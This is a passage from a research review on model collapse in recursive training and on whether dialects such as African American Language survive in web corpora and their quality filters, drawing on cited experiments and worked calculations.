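Other tests of bias gave mixed results. On SoFA, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different groups, the bias score doubled in the seeded setting. On CrowS-Pairs, which pairs a stereotyped sentence with a slightly altered one, the model gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in 57.8% of pairs at the start and 55.6% at the end.

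Some of the results for single professions look like tail loss. Men are about 9% of the nurses in the test data. The model was already 9 percentage points worse at recognising male nurses than female ones after its first training, and 43 points worse after five seeded rounds. But the gap did not generally grow fastest where one gender was rarest. It grew from 21 points to 49 among attorneys, where the less common gender makes up about 38%, but shrank from 15 points to 5 among rappers, where that share is about 10%. In some professions the gap also swung widely. For physicians it went from 15 points to 29, 15, 5, 44 and then 12.

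The pattern fits a strengthening of gender stereotypes better than a loss of whatever is rare. The experiment also measured how well a model reads biographies of men and women, all written in similar English prose. It did not test whether the model can still produce a particular variety of English.

In most professions, the variety of vocabulary changed only a little over the five rounds, while some of the gender gaps changed a lot. A diversity score for the whole output could likewise stay level while a model's treatment of one dialect changed.

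Proskurina and colleagues also print successive versions of one dietitian's biography. In the original, she studied the Mediterranean diet in Italy, teaches Pilates and doesn't believe in diets. In later rounds, she has a series of degrees, hospital posts and clinical interests that could belong to almost any dietitian. They caution that one biography can't represent the whole distribution, but it illustrates how specific details can disappear from text that remains fluent.

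### Bags that stop looking like bags

Counting a group can also mislead, because the count can stay steady while the group's members change. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, demonstrated this with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing and accessories. They mixed pictures of T-shirts and bags, 20% of them bags, and trained an image generator on 128 pictures at a time. In the main comparison, each of six rounds of retraining used 72 fresh real pictures and 56 that the previous generator had produced.

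Zhang and colleagues used the same classifier in every round to identify which pictures were bags. They also defined a core of typical bags, for which the classifier's confidence was at least as high as for the median real bag. The core therefore contained about half of the real bags, or 10% of all the pictures.

In one set of runs, the researchers slightly distorted each generated picture by adding random noise to its compressed form before returning it to the training set. After six rounds, the classifier still labelled more than 20% of the output as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57.4% of its original level. Without the added noise, that share fell to 81.9% of its original level.

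They traced this to two effects of the noise. It changed some T-shirts enough for the classifier to label them as bags, which raised the share of bags among the returned pictures from 21.8% to 24.0% in an average round. It also made typical bags less typical, and the share of typical bags among the same pictures fell from 6.5% to 2.8%.

The outcome varied between runs. With noise, 35% of the chains ended with less than half of the original share of typical bags, compared with 9% without it. Rarer categories seem to be lost more easily. Zhang and colleagues ran 16 further settings without noise, in which bags made up between 1.25% and 12.5% of the pictures. In 15 of those settings, more than a fifth of the chains lost over half of their typical bags. Some of those chains also had fewer real pictures to learn from, so rarity may not be the only reason.

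Each round used only 128 training pictures, so chance has a large effect. The category studied was also never extremely rare. The experiment shows that a category's count and its typical members don't always change together, but it gives no rate that one could apply to text.

Zhang and colleagues were mainly trying to predict such losses without running every chain in full. They measured how a generator responds to one round of training and used that to calculate the risk after six rounds. On simple two-dimensional data, this worked for nine of the ten kinds of generator, with an average error of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, the error was 16 points, because stray samples piled up from round to round, which a single round did not reveal. A test of one generation may therefore be a poor guide to whether a rare form survives several.

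### What a count of "be" could miss

The bags suggest how a count of AAL markers, such as "be" after "he" or "they", could miss a decline in the dialect. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a human corpus contain such a marker, and that 500 of them are in consistent AAL, meaning that the rest of their grammar also belongs to the dialect. Several generations later, a sample of the same size has 1,050 documents with the marker, but only 287 in consistent AAL. The count has risen by 5%, while the number of documents in consistent AAL has fallen by 43%, the same proportion as the typical bags.

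Documents could leave the core if the model kept an occasional "be" but changed everything around it to WME. For example, it might change "He be working late, they tired" to "He be working late, and they are tired", which keeps the "be" but restores the dropped "are".

The model could also add the marker to text that was never in AAL. It might produce the ungrammatical "he be driving right now". A search for "he be" would count this as AAL, though a speaker of the dialect would probably hear it as a mistake or a parody.

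Zhang and colleagues deliberately added noise to their pictures before training on them. Nobody does this with text, but language models introduce errors of their own, as the later generations of OPT-125M did. These experiments did not test whether such errors scatter dialect markers into mainstream sentences, and the question remains open.

For a better count, researchers would check whether each "be" has a habitual meaning and whether other features of AAL appear in the same document. People would have to label at least some of the examples, because classifiers are still unreliable at this. Requiring many features at once would exclude some genuine AAL along with the imitations, so researchers would first need to measure how the features combine in human writing, and then look for changes in that pattern from one model generation to the next.

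## Does keeping human text in the training set prevent the loss?

Keeping human text in the training set mostly prevents the steady rise in average error that early experiments found, but it doesn't guarantee that rare forms stay as frequent as they were. Most of the evidence concerns average error or overall variance, and a small dialect could disappear with almost no effect on either.

### Replace, accumulate and a fixed budget

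The main objection to warnings about collapse is that most early experiments discarded the old data each round and trained the next model only on its predecessor's output. Developers don't work this way. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, existing text stays on the internet after a model is trained, and the leading laboratories already hold large collections of human text.

Suppose a developer starts with 10,000 human documents, and each model then generates another 10,000. The tenth model's training set depends on the procedure:

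- Under *replace*, it consists of the 10,000 documents that the ninth model generated and has no human text.
- Under *accumulate*, it consists of all 100,000 documents so far, of which 10,000 are human.
- Under accumulate with a fixed budget, the developer draws 10,000 documents at random from those 100,000, so about 1,000 are human.

Under accumulate, the number of human documents stays the same, but their share of the training set still falls towards zero. The fixed budget covers the case where computing power grows more slowly than the supply of text.

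The objection doesn't apply to every early experiment, because Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original Wikipedia data in one setting. The damage in that setting was minor.

### Children's stories and faces

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replace and accumulate directly. They used TinyStories, a collection of about 470 million tokens of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. In each generation, they trained a new model of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch and had it generate a collection as large as the original.

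When they replaced the data, error on the original kind of story rose with each generation. This happened with every model size and at both temperatures, 0.3 and 1.0, but faster at 0.3. When they accumulated the data, the error stayed level or fell. Accumulating also gives later models more text to learn from, so they ran a control in which the training set grew at the same rate but contained only generated stories. The error still rose, though more slowly than when they replaced the data, so the amount of text does not explain the whole difference.

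However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rather than people, wrote the original stories in deliberately simple English, so many rare forms of language were probably already missing when the experiment started.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image generators on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. Under replace, the generated faces eventually became nearly identical. Under accumulate, the error still rose, but much more slowly, and the faces continued to vary in major features such as gender. However, the generators no longer seemed to produce smaller details such as glasses and accessories. This observation comes from looking at sample pictures, not from counting, but it is the result in the study that most closely resembles tail loss.

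### Why the error levels off

To explain the difference, Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed linear regression, which fits a straight line to noisy data. Each generation uses the previous fit to produce new data, adds fresh noise and fits again.

The first model learns from real data alone and has error *E*. When each generation's data replaces the earlier data, every generation adds another *E*, so the error after *n* generations is *nE*. When the data accumulates instead, the *i*-th generation supplies only 1/*i* of the training data at the time it joins. The error is a squared quantity, so that generation's noise adds only *E*/*i*². The total is *E*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times *E*. After ten generations, the error is 10*E* if the data is replaced and 1.55*E* if it accumulates.

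Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended this limit to a large family of standard statistical models when the datasets are large. The limit is relative to the first model's error, so if that model was poor at some kind of text, its successors could be as poor or somewhat worse without exceeding the limit.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, worked out how variance changes when the data follow a single bell curve. Each generation calculates the mean and variance of its training data, then draws *n* new points from the bell curve with those values. Under replace, the variance shrinks towards zero. With 100 points per generation, a typical chain loses half its variance about every 70 generations.

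When data accumulates across generations, the expected variance settles at sin(*x*)/*x* times the original, where *x* = π/√*n* and *n* is the number of points per generation. With 100 points, *x* is 0.314 and sin(*x*) is 0.309, so about 98.4% of the variance remains however many generations follow. The ratio sin(*x*)/*x* is the product of the factors 1 − 1/(*nk*²) over all generations *k*. The first generation therefore removes 1% of the variance, the second 0.25% and the third 0.11%, and later generations remove little more. With ten points per generation, about 84% of the variance remains.

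Kazdan and colleagues found the same contrast in larger language models. They repeatedly fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 instruction-following examples. Error on real examples climbed when model-generated data replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to the earlier data.

They tested the fixed budget in five settings, including language models trained from scratch on TinyStories. The error was higher than under accumulate and lower than under replace, and it usually levelled off. Schaeffer and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet proved it would stay level.

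### A forecast that includes lost tails

Some of the dispute about collapse comes from differing definitions, of which Schaeffer and colleagues identified eight. Three concern average error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or growth without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution: its variance shrinks towards zero, its modes disappear or blend together, its tail disappears, or the model produces material unlike anything in the real data. The last is a change in how much a model improves with more data.

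Schaeffer and colleagues weighted earlier studies by how closely their conditions matched the training of leading models. They concluded that average error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit, because human text accumulates along with generated text. They calculated that if chance were the only cause of collapse, developers could train trillions of models on a web-sized corpus before noticing the start of total collapse.

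They are much less reassuring about rare material. They expect models to lose some of the tail of the real data and some modes, though they can't tell how much or how fast. They also say that, to their knowledge, nobody had linked data accumulation to measures other than average error. So the best-known rebuttal of collapse warnings doesn't settle whether accumulation protects rare forms.

The forecast also assumes that filters will keep improving the quality of training data. Kazdan and colleagues call their experiments pessimistic because they did no quality filtering. Assuming that filters help is reasonable for average error, but a filter that scores White Mainstream English (WME) above African American Language (AAL) could lower average error while removing AAL.

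### Can a small amount of generated text still do harm?

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic about mixing real and generated data. They say that a model can collapse, meaning that beyond some point more data stop improving it, when as little as 1% of the training set is generated. They say this persists unless the generated share shrinks to almost nothing.

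In the simplest version of their theory, also a linear regression, the error is approximately σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*², where *n* is the number of training examples, *d* is the number of values the model has to learn, and σ² is the noise in the data. The share of those examples that are generated is *p*, and *c*² measures how much the pattern in the generated data differs from the real one. Adding more data shrinks the first term but not the second.

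When *c*² is 1, a model trained on a half-generated training set has an error of at least 0.25. If only 1% of the set is generated, the minimum is 0.0001, which is 2,500 times lower. Any fixed share above zero leaves some error that more data can't remove, but at a share as low as 1%, a developer might never have enough data to notice it.

This result is compatible with the one for accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues fixed the amount of data per generation and increased the number of generations. Their generated data differed from the real pattern only because of noise in a finite sample. Dohmatob and colleagues increased the amount of data while the difference between generated and real data stayed the same. Error can therefore remain bounded over many generations yet stop falling as the training set grows. The assumption of a fixed difference seems more relevant to rare forms, because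 a low temperature or top-p sampling distorts a model's output no matter how much text it generates.

Experiments give mixed support to the more pessimistic view. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on children's stories that a language model had written, even moderate amounts of further generated text slowed its improvement. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Gemma model on different mixtures of real and generated examples. Adding some generated examples reduced the error when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer, but almost always increased it when there were more.

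*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examined a single round of training at larger scale and found that generated text does not necessarily worsen average performance. Most of the benefit came from a model's rephrasings of existing documents, while newly generated textbook-style text often did harm. Rephrasing might preserve what an AAL speaker wrote about car brakes but convert the grammar to WME, a change that a test of average performance would be unlikely to detect.

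### Fixed and fresh human data

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder), trained a chain of image generators on generated images, with and without real ones. When they kept a fixed set of real images in the training data, the quality or diversity of the output still declined, though more slowly than with generated images alone. When they added enough fresh real images in every generation, neither declined.

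They also tested settings that make generated images cleaner and more typical but less varied, much as a lower temperature does with text. In chains of models trained only on generated images, these settings preserved quality but made diversity fall faster.

Schaeffer and colleagues report that one result led to a dispute over the definition of collapse. A score for the difference between generated and real faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as collapse because the output had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it was better seen as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the output had stopped getting worse. If a dialect lost half its share and then lost no more, both descriptions would be correct.

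Bertrand, Bose and colleagues show in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) that a fixed set of real data keeps retraining stable if λ(1 + *L*ε/α) is less than 1/2. Here λ is the weight of generated data relative to real data, ε is the distance between the first model and the real distribution, and *L* and α describe how sharply the training objective curves. Even if the first model is perfect (ε = 0), the condition requires generated data to have less than half the weight of real data, and the limit is lower for a worse first model.

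Schaeffer and colleagues stress that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a chain can violate it without collapsing. They also object that the theory starts each model from its predecessor's parameters, since they knew of no leading model trained that way. Stability is also a limited guarantee for dialect, because it means only that later models stay close to the first one. If the first model rarely produced AAL, a perfectly stable chain would rarely produce it either.

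Developers cannot use any of these results to work out how much fresh data a dialect needs. Seddik and colleagues also conclude that developers have to choose the amount of generated data carefully even when they add real data, but their model covers only sampling error. Fresh data may also not be enough. In the bag experiment by Zhang and colleagues, typical bags became rarer even though more than half of the training pictures in each round were fresh and real.

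### What average error and variance can miss

Suppose 0.01% of documents are in a particular dialect, and a model comes to produce them 100 times less often. It retains the grammar, so it can still continue a passage in the dialect as well as before. A model's error on a document is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives that document, so the error rises by 4.6 if the probability falls by a factor of 100.

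Only one document in 10,000 is in the dialect, so if the dialect nearly disappeared, the average error per document would rise by less than 0.0005. A 500-token document with an error of 2 per token has a total error of 1,000, so the rise would be less than one part in two million, far too little to see in the experiments on accumulation.

Variance can also stay nearly the same when a dialect disappears. Suppose the dialect again makes up 0.01% of the data and forms a cluster ten standard deviations from the centre. It contributes about 0.0001 × 10², or 1%, of the total variance. Losing the whole cluster would therefore reduce variance by less than the 1.6% that accumulation loses with 100 points per generation. A single bell curve couldn't represent the separate cluster, so the dialect would be missing from even the first model's output.

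### A dialect in an accumulating corpus

Keeping human text in the training set helps protect a dialect. Suppose 100 of the developer's original 10,000 documents are in AAL, and AAL's share of each model's output is a fixed fraction of its share of that model's training data. The table shows the expected number of AAL documents in the tenth model's training set. The accumulated set has 100,000 documents, and the other two have 10,000 each.

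| Fraction of the share that models reproduce | Replace | Accumulate | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39 | 822 | 82 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 352 | 35 |
| None | 0 | 100 | 10 |

If each model produces the dialect at half its share in the training data, the dialect almost disappears under replace. Under accumulate, the number of AAL documents more than triples, but their share of the corpus still falls from 1% to about 0.35%. The decline slows with each generation because the new output is a smaller part of the total, but without fresh human text the share would keep falling towards zero. These figures assume that the fraction reproduced stays constant, though at a low temperature it could fall as the dialect becomes rarer.

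The fixed budget makes individual features more likely to go missing by chance. If only six of the original documents contain some construction and no model ever reproduces it, the tenth model's training set will lack it about 53% of the time. The construction can still return in a later sample because the six documents remain in the larger collection, whereas under replace it could not.

Fresh human text can stop the decline, but AAL's share may still settle at a low level. Suppose half of the new text in each round is human, with AAL at its original share, and models again reproduce half the share in their training data. AAL then settles at about 67% of its original share. If only a tenth of the new text is human, it settles at about 18%. A developer would also need to recognise which new text is human, which becomes harder as generated text spreads on the web.

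These results depend on what the first corpus contained. If a filter had removed the 100 AAL documents before the developer trained the first model, every number in the table would be zero, even if the developer kept the rest of the corpus forever.

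## Is dialect a statistical tail, and how much of it is in training corpora?

Dialect is in the statistical tail of web text, however common it is among its speakers. Deas and colleagues estimate that African American Language (AAL) accounts for less than 0.2% of the documents in every open corpus they examined, and many of the documents they counted contain no AAL or do not seem to come from AAL speakers. How a dialect would disappear also depends on how it is distributed in the corpus, since some documents are in dialect throughout and others have a few dialect features in otherwise mainstream prose.

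### Separate documents and scattered features

Documents written entirely in dialect can form a small mode of their own. A model then learns both how common they are and how their grammar works. It can lose much of what it learned about their frequency while keeping most of the grammar, so that it rarely produces the dialect unprompted but can still continue a passage of it.

Suppose that 0.07% of a model's output is in AAL, and that a marker such as "he be" is 50 times as likely in an AAL document as in any other. Each marker in a prompt then raises the odds that the rest of the document is in AAL by a factor of 50. The table shows the resulting probabilities, and how they change if AAL becomes ten times rarer.

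| Markers in the prompt | AAL at 0.07% of output | AAL at 0.007% of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | 0.007% |
| One | 3.4% | 0.35% |
| Two | 64% | 15% |
| Three | 99% | 90% |

A tester who used prompts with three markers would hardly notice the tenfold loss, although the calculation treats the markers as independent evidence, which probably exaggerates their effect. The loss would still matter for the next generation of models if developers generated their training text mostly with neutral prompts. And if a corpus has too little AAL for a model to learn the grammar, no prompt can make the model produce it.

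Some evidence suggests that models represent AAL separately. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave nine models the same reasoning questions in AAL and in standard American English. Using only a model's internal state as it answered, a simple classifier could identify which version the model had received with at least 99% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 86% when Yang split the text into single characters, so the usual division into tokens does not explain the result.

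Yang also compared how each text would change a model's weights during training. These changes differed more between the two versions of a question than between two unrelated documents in standard English. Extra mainstream text about car repair may therefore do little to replace lost AAL text on the same subject. But the AAL questions were in dialect throughout, and Yang did not train any model on its own output. The study supports the idea of a separate mode but does not test how that mode would be lost.

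Naming a variety in a prompt may not be enough to make a model write in it. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, asked ten models encyclopedic questions and used software to classify the answers as American or British English. By default, 79% of GPT-4o's answers were American, and 45% still were when the prompt asked for British English. For StableLM-2, a much smaller model, the share fell only from 74% to 70%.

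Scattered dialect features are more likely to disappear, because the surrounding text does little to make a model produce them. One example is Straattaal ("street language"), which young people in Dutch cities use. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) describes it mainly as Dutch with words from Sranan, Papiamento, English and Moroccan heritage languages, such as "doekoe" for money. Even people who might speak it find its boundaries vague. Of the study's 83 participants, 21 changed their answer when asked a second time whether they used it.

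If 5% of informal Dutch posts about money use "doekoe" and the rest use the standard "geld", a model that always picks the likelier word will never write "doekoe". It may still produce as many informal posts about money as people do, with the same opinions, so a count of documents would show no change.

Most written dialect probably lies between these two cases. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) notes that people who write South Tyrolean German may borrow spelling conventions from standard German, and that a model also tends towards the standard because it was trained on far more of it.

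*BERnaT* (Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to mark each sentence of Basque text as standard or non-standard, then averaged the non-standard share over the documents in each source. The average was 0.1% in Wikipedia, 1.9% in CulturaX (a corpus drawn largely from Common Crawl), 14% in social media posts and 73% in a collection of older literature. These figures give only a rough idea of how dialect is distributed, because "non-standard" also includes slang and historical spelling.

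In CulturaX, the share of non-standard sentences per document had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If these sentences were evenly scattered, chance would make documents of average length, about 400 words, differ by only about 3 points. Very short documents could account for some of the excess, but non-standard Basque on the web seems to cluster in a minority of documents, which is closer to a separate mode than to an even spread.

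### AAL in open corpora

To find AAL in the corpora, Deas and colleagues used a classifier that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built from tweets in 2016. The classifier treats a text as a possible mixture of language varieties and gives each variety a probability. Deas and colleagues counted a document as AAL if AAL was the most probable variety. For the four largest corpora, they ran the classifier on samples of 250 gigabytes each. The table gives their results for eight corpora.

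| Corpus | Documents examined | Labelled AAL | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 176 million (sample) | 684,099 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 109,333 | 0.08% |
| C4 | 365 million | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 2,684 | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 63,189 | 0.007% |
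| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 15,907 | 0.0009% |

The figure for RedPajama-v2 is the least certain. Its margin of error is 0.09 percentage points, and the share calculated from the raw counts is closer to 0.4%, so only the order of magnitude is reliable.

The share of documents labeled AAL varies widely between corpora. RefinedWeb and RedPajama have about the same number of documents, but RefinedWeb has 18 times as many with the AAL label. RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered pool from which developers make their own selections, has the highest share. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only text that a classifier rates as educational, has the lowest, at about one document in 113,000. Deas and colleagues, who tested filtering separately, attribute the range to both filtering and the developers' choice of sources.

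African American Language (AAL) is almost certainly underrepresented compared with US demographics, but nobody knows what the right share would be. Many African Americans do not speak AAL, those who do may write in White Mainstream English online, and an English corpus also contains text from other countries.

### What native speakers found

The classifier's labels are unreliable. Three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics read 1,054 of the texts it had selected from C4, including some that C4's blocklist had removed. They rated how far each text showed features of AAL, and their ratings agreed well.

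The annotators found AAL features in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a 50–60% probability of being AAL. This proportion fell as the probability rose, to 30.9% at 80–90% and 23.0% above 90%.

This is probably because the classifier relies on words that are common in tweets by African Americans. Such words make up almost all of a page of search terms and rappers' names, whereas a real conversation also contains many ordinary English words. Researchers who want a clean sample of AAL often keep only texts with an AAL probability of at least 80%. In C4, about 70% of those texts would have no AAL features. Deas and colleagues used the same threshold to select web documents for their test of filters, so the web portion of the test may compare WME with a lot of text that is not AAL.

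These checks allow a rough correction of the figure for C4. The annotators read only texts with an AAL probability of at least 50%, and C4 has about 60,000 of these. If AAL is as common in each probability band of C4 as the annotators found, about 25,000 of those documents contain AAL features. Nobody checked the other 220,000 or so documents with the label, so AAL's share of C4 could be anywhere from about 0.007%, if none of them contains AAL, to just under 0.07%, if all of them do.

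However, the annotators did not look for AAL in documents that the classifier had labeled as something else. Those documents might include, for example, a family story with dropped verbs but no Twitter vocabulary, so the true share could be higher than any of these estimates.

### Lyrics, adverts and imitations

The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Of these, 70% (about 36% of all the texts with AAL features) seemed to be automatically generated, and the rest (about 15%) seemed to be imitations by people. The remaining 49% were plausibly authentic. By this estimate, only about 12,000 of the 60,000 C4 documents that the classifier labelled most confidently came from native speakers.

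Some of the C4 texts that annotators judged non-human may have been written by people. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, readers judged 21% of human-written AAL texts to be unnatural or probably not human. The non-human category also covered advertisements, not just language model output. C4 dates from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, so much of this text was probably spam and automatically assembled web pages.

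In one of the human-written imitations of African American Language (AAL), a corporate account urged readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". Others came from online forums. Deas and colleagues say that such imitations often exaggerate features of AAL.

Song lyrics are another large source. About 12% of the C4 documents labelled AAL share a run of at least eight tokens with a hip hop lyric. Deas and colleagues consider this an underestimate because their collection of lyrics was incomplete and spelling variants such as "goin" for "going" prevent a match. But eight tokens may be only six or seven words, and some everyday phrases of that length will match a lyric by accident.

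Some of the text given the label is also in other languages or varieties. The annotators found a Bible passage in Hawai'ian Creole, which shares spellings such as "dat" with online AAL. One lyric quoted by Deas and colleagues, which includes the line "Catch am, catch am!", appears to be in Nigerian Pidgin.

C4 also represents AAL grammar unevenly. Dropped "is" and "are" and multiple negatives are among the most common AAL features in the corpus before blocklist filtering, as they are in speech. But sentences like "Can't nobody beat him", meaning "Nobody can beat him", are extremely rare in the corpus, although many AAL speakers use this construction.

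The annotators also judged 28.9% of the AAL texts in C4 inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. The stereotype figure means little, because the annotators agreed on it no more often than by chance. Their agreement on what was inappropriate was only slightly better.

### How a model could learn a caricature

A model that reproduced AAL's share of C4 exactly would also reproduce this mixture of sources. Suppose native speakers use habitual "be" in 10% of the places where their grammar allows it, while people imitating them use it in 60%. If a corpus contains equal amounts of native and imitated text, a model that learns the average will use it in 35%, more than three times the native rate. A model trained on its output would learn from text in which even the documents that resemble native speech overuse "be".

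Repetition could make this worse. Many websites copy the same lyrics, and LeBrun and colleagues found that models learn repeated sentences best. Lyrics might therefore survive many generations of training while ordinary conversation, which is rarely copied, gradually disappears.

However, a large model may learn that an advert and a forum post use "be" differently, rather than simply averaging its sources, and so stay closer to native usage when it continues a native speaker's writing. Caricature seems more likely when the prompt only specifies AAL, without indicating which of the model's sources to imitate. This is an inference from the contents of the corpora, since Deas and colleagues did not train models on them.

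Models can also learn stereotypes about who speaks a dialect. Oldenhof and colleagues asked seven models to assign Straattaal and standard Dutch words to pairs of names, with one name in each pair suggesting a migrant background. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means a complete match with the stereotype, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, but Qwen3-30B scored only 0.05. Dutch participants in a similar test made the same association. Even if it used the words accurately, a model with this bias might give Straattaal only to certain kinds of characters.

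### Counts for other varieties

Some varieties that a model may neglect are not rare. Nayeem and Rafiei counted 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six corpora and found the American forms more common in each. In C4, British forms accounted for 25% of usage where the two varieties differ in spelling and 33% where they differ in vocabulary. About 26% of whole documents leaned British, more than 300 times the share that Deas and colleagues found for AAL. Because Nayeem and Rafiei's method classifies every document as either American or British, it cannot show how much Indian or Nigerian English a corpus contains.

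For those varieties, researchers can use collections assembled for linguistic study. *DiaLLM* (2026) reports further training of language models on 18 national and regional parts of the International Corpus of English, which came to 19.9 million tokens after cleaning, including 1.3 million from Nigeria and 1.4 million from Jamaica. Together, the 18 parts are roughly 0.01% the size of C4, which has about 156 billion tokens. This comparison suggests how little carefully collected text is available, but it doesn't measure how much Nigerian or Jamaican English is on the web.

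The figures for regional German also describe specialist collections, not web corpora. Platzgummer and colleagues compared the number of speakers of several dialects with the largest resource for each in OPUS, a public collection of translated texts. Bavarian has about 15 million speakers and 156,237 words, or about one word for every 96 speakers. East Franconian, with 4.9 million speakers, and Upper Saxon, with 2 million, have no words in OPUS. The number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of text. Kölsch, the dialect of Cologne, has about 250,000 speakers and 6,940 words, more than twice as many words as Alemannic, which has over 7 million speakers.

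The same unevenness appears within smaller languages. *Classifying several dialectal Nawatl varieties* (2026) describes a corpus of 4,746 documents in 25 varieties of Nawatl, an Indigenous language of Mexico. Eleven have fewer than three documents each. The researchers left out documents that mixed several varieties, including Wikipedia pages, so their counts favour varieties that appear in separate documents. Developers may also exclude a variety from the start. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a corpus for training models on Standard Somali, does not cover Maay Maay.

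Counts of dialect text also depend on how the text is labelled. OPUS catalogues text by standard language codes, and South Tyrolean German, which about 300,000 people use every day, does not have one. Any South Tyrolean text in OPUS would appear under Bavarian or German, and a search by code could not separate it from the rest.

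## Which texts do quality and toxicity filters remove?

C4's blocklist removed about 37% of the documents labelled African American Language (AAL) but only 8% of all documents. Most quality filters that researchers have tested also score AAL lower than White Mainstream English (WME). But filters respond to a text's subject, length and genre as well as its grammar, so it is uncertain how much of the gap comes from dialect alone.

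### Rules and language detectors

The simplest filters apply fixed rules. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) lists the main rules used to make C4 from the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl. One rule drops every line that has fewer than three words or lacks closing punctuation, and another drops documents with fewer than five sentences. Filters other than the blocklist removed most of the discarded documents, reducing the English total from 1.1 billion to 395 million.

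None of these rules refers to dialect, but the punctuation rule could remove most lines from a page of song lyrics or casual posts written without full stops. Dodge and colleagues analysed only the blocklist, so the effect of the punctuation rule on AAL is unknown.

Many developers filter text with rules borrowed from Gopher, a DeepMind model. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 of these rules, which set limits on length, repetition and symbols and require some very common English words. One of those words is "be", so a habitual "be" would help a document pass.

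The cutoffs for language detectors vary widely. C4's developers required a 99% probability of English from a program called langdetect, while Meta accepted 50% from another program, fastText, for its first LLaMA models.

### Resemblance to a reference

Many quality filters are classifiers trained to separate a reference collection that the developers consider good from ordinary web text. OpenAI's reference collection for GPT-3 consisted of Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) built a replica of the GPT-3 filter from 240 million words of similar reference text and 240 million words of Common Crawl. The replica classified about 92% of the test material correctly.

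The replica gives each word or short phrase a weight, which is positive if the phrase is evidence that a document comes from the reference collection and negative if it is evidence that the document comes from the general web. It adds up the weights in a document to get a total *s*, and the document's score is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A document with a total of 0 scores 50%. If "he be" had a weight of −1, adding the phrase to that document once would lower the score to 27%, and adding it twice would lower it to 12%. The weights reflect only which phrases distinguish the two collections, so the score doesn't measure whether a document is true or well argued.

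Developers also use the scores in different ways. OpenAI sampled documents at random, giving higher-scoring ones better odds, so it kept some low-scoring documents. Others keep every document above a cutoff and discard the rest.

A perplexity filter needs only a reference corpus. It usually trains a small n-gram model on Wikipedia and favours documents that the model predicts well. Suppose a 100-word post contains five words to which the model assigns a probability 100 times lower than it assigns to their mainstream equivalents. The post's perplexity is then 100^(5/100), or about 1.26, times what it would be with the mainstream words, which could push a borderline document over the filter's limit.

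Two filters with the same reference can score text differently. Lucy and colleagues compared a Wikipedia classifier with a Wikipedia perplexity filter and found a correlation of only 0.38 between their average scores for 50 topics. The perplexity filter's scores correlated much more strongly with those of fastText's language detector, at 0.86.

### Ratings from a language model

Newer filters are often trained on a language model's ratings. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes this process for FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of the web corpus FineWeb. The developers had Meta's Llama-3-70B rate a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points for each criterion a page met. Rating every page this way would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller model, with 110 million parameters, to predict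 the ratings and used it to score the rest of the corpus. The filter typically removes pages that score below 3.

DataComp-LM (DCLM), a project for comparing ways to select training data, produced another influential filter, a fastText classifier that needs little enough compute to run on billions of pages. According to *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), the classifier's examples of good text were synthetic instructions and answers from OpenHermes 2.5 and highly rated posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A document therefore scores well if it resembles a helpful answer to a question.

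Emami Gohari and colleagues at IBM combined DCLM's classifier with one of their own. They gave theirs 200,000 examples of good text, 190,000 of them textbooks, blog posts, stories and similar documents generated by the model Mixtral. If Mixtral rarely produces AAL, almost none of the classifier's examples of good text are in AAL.

### C4's blocklist

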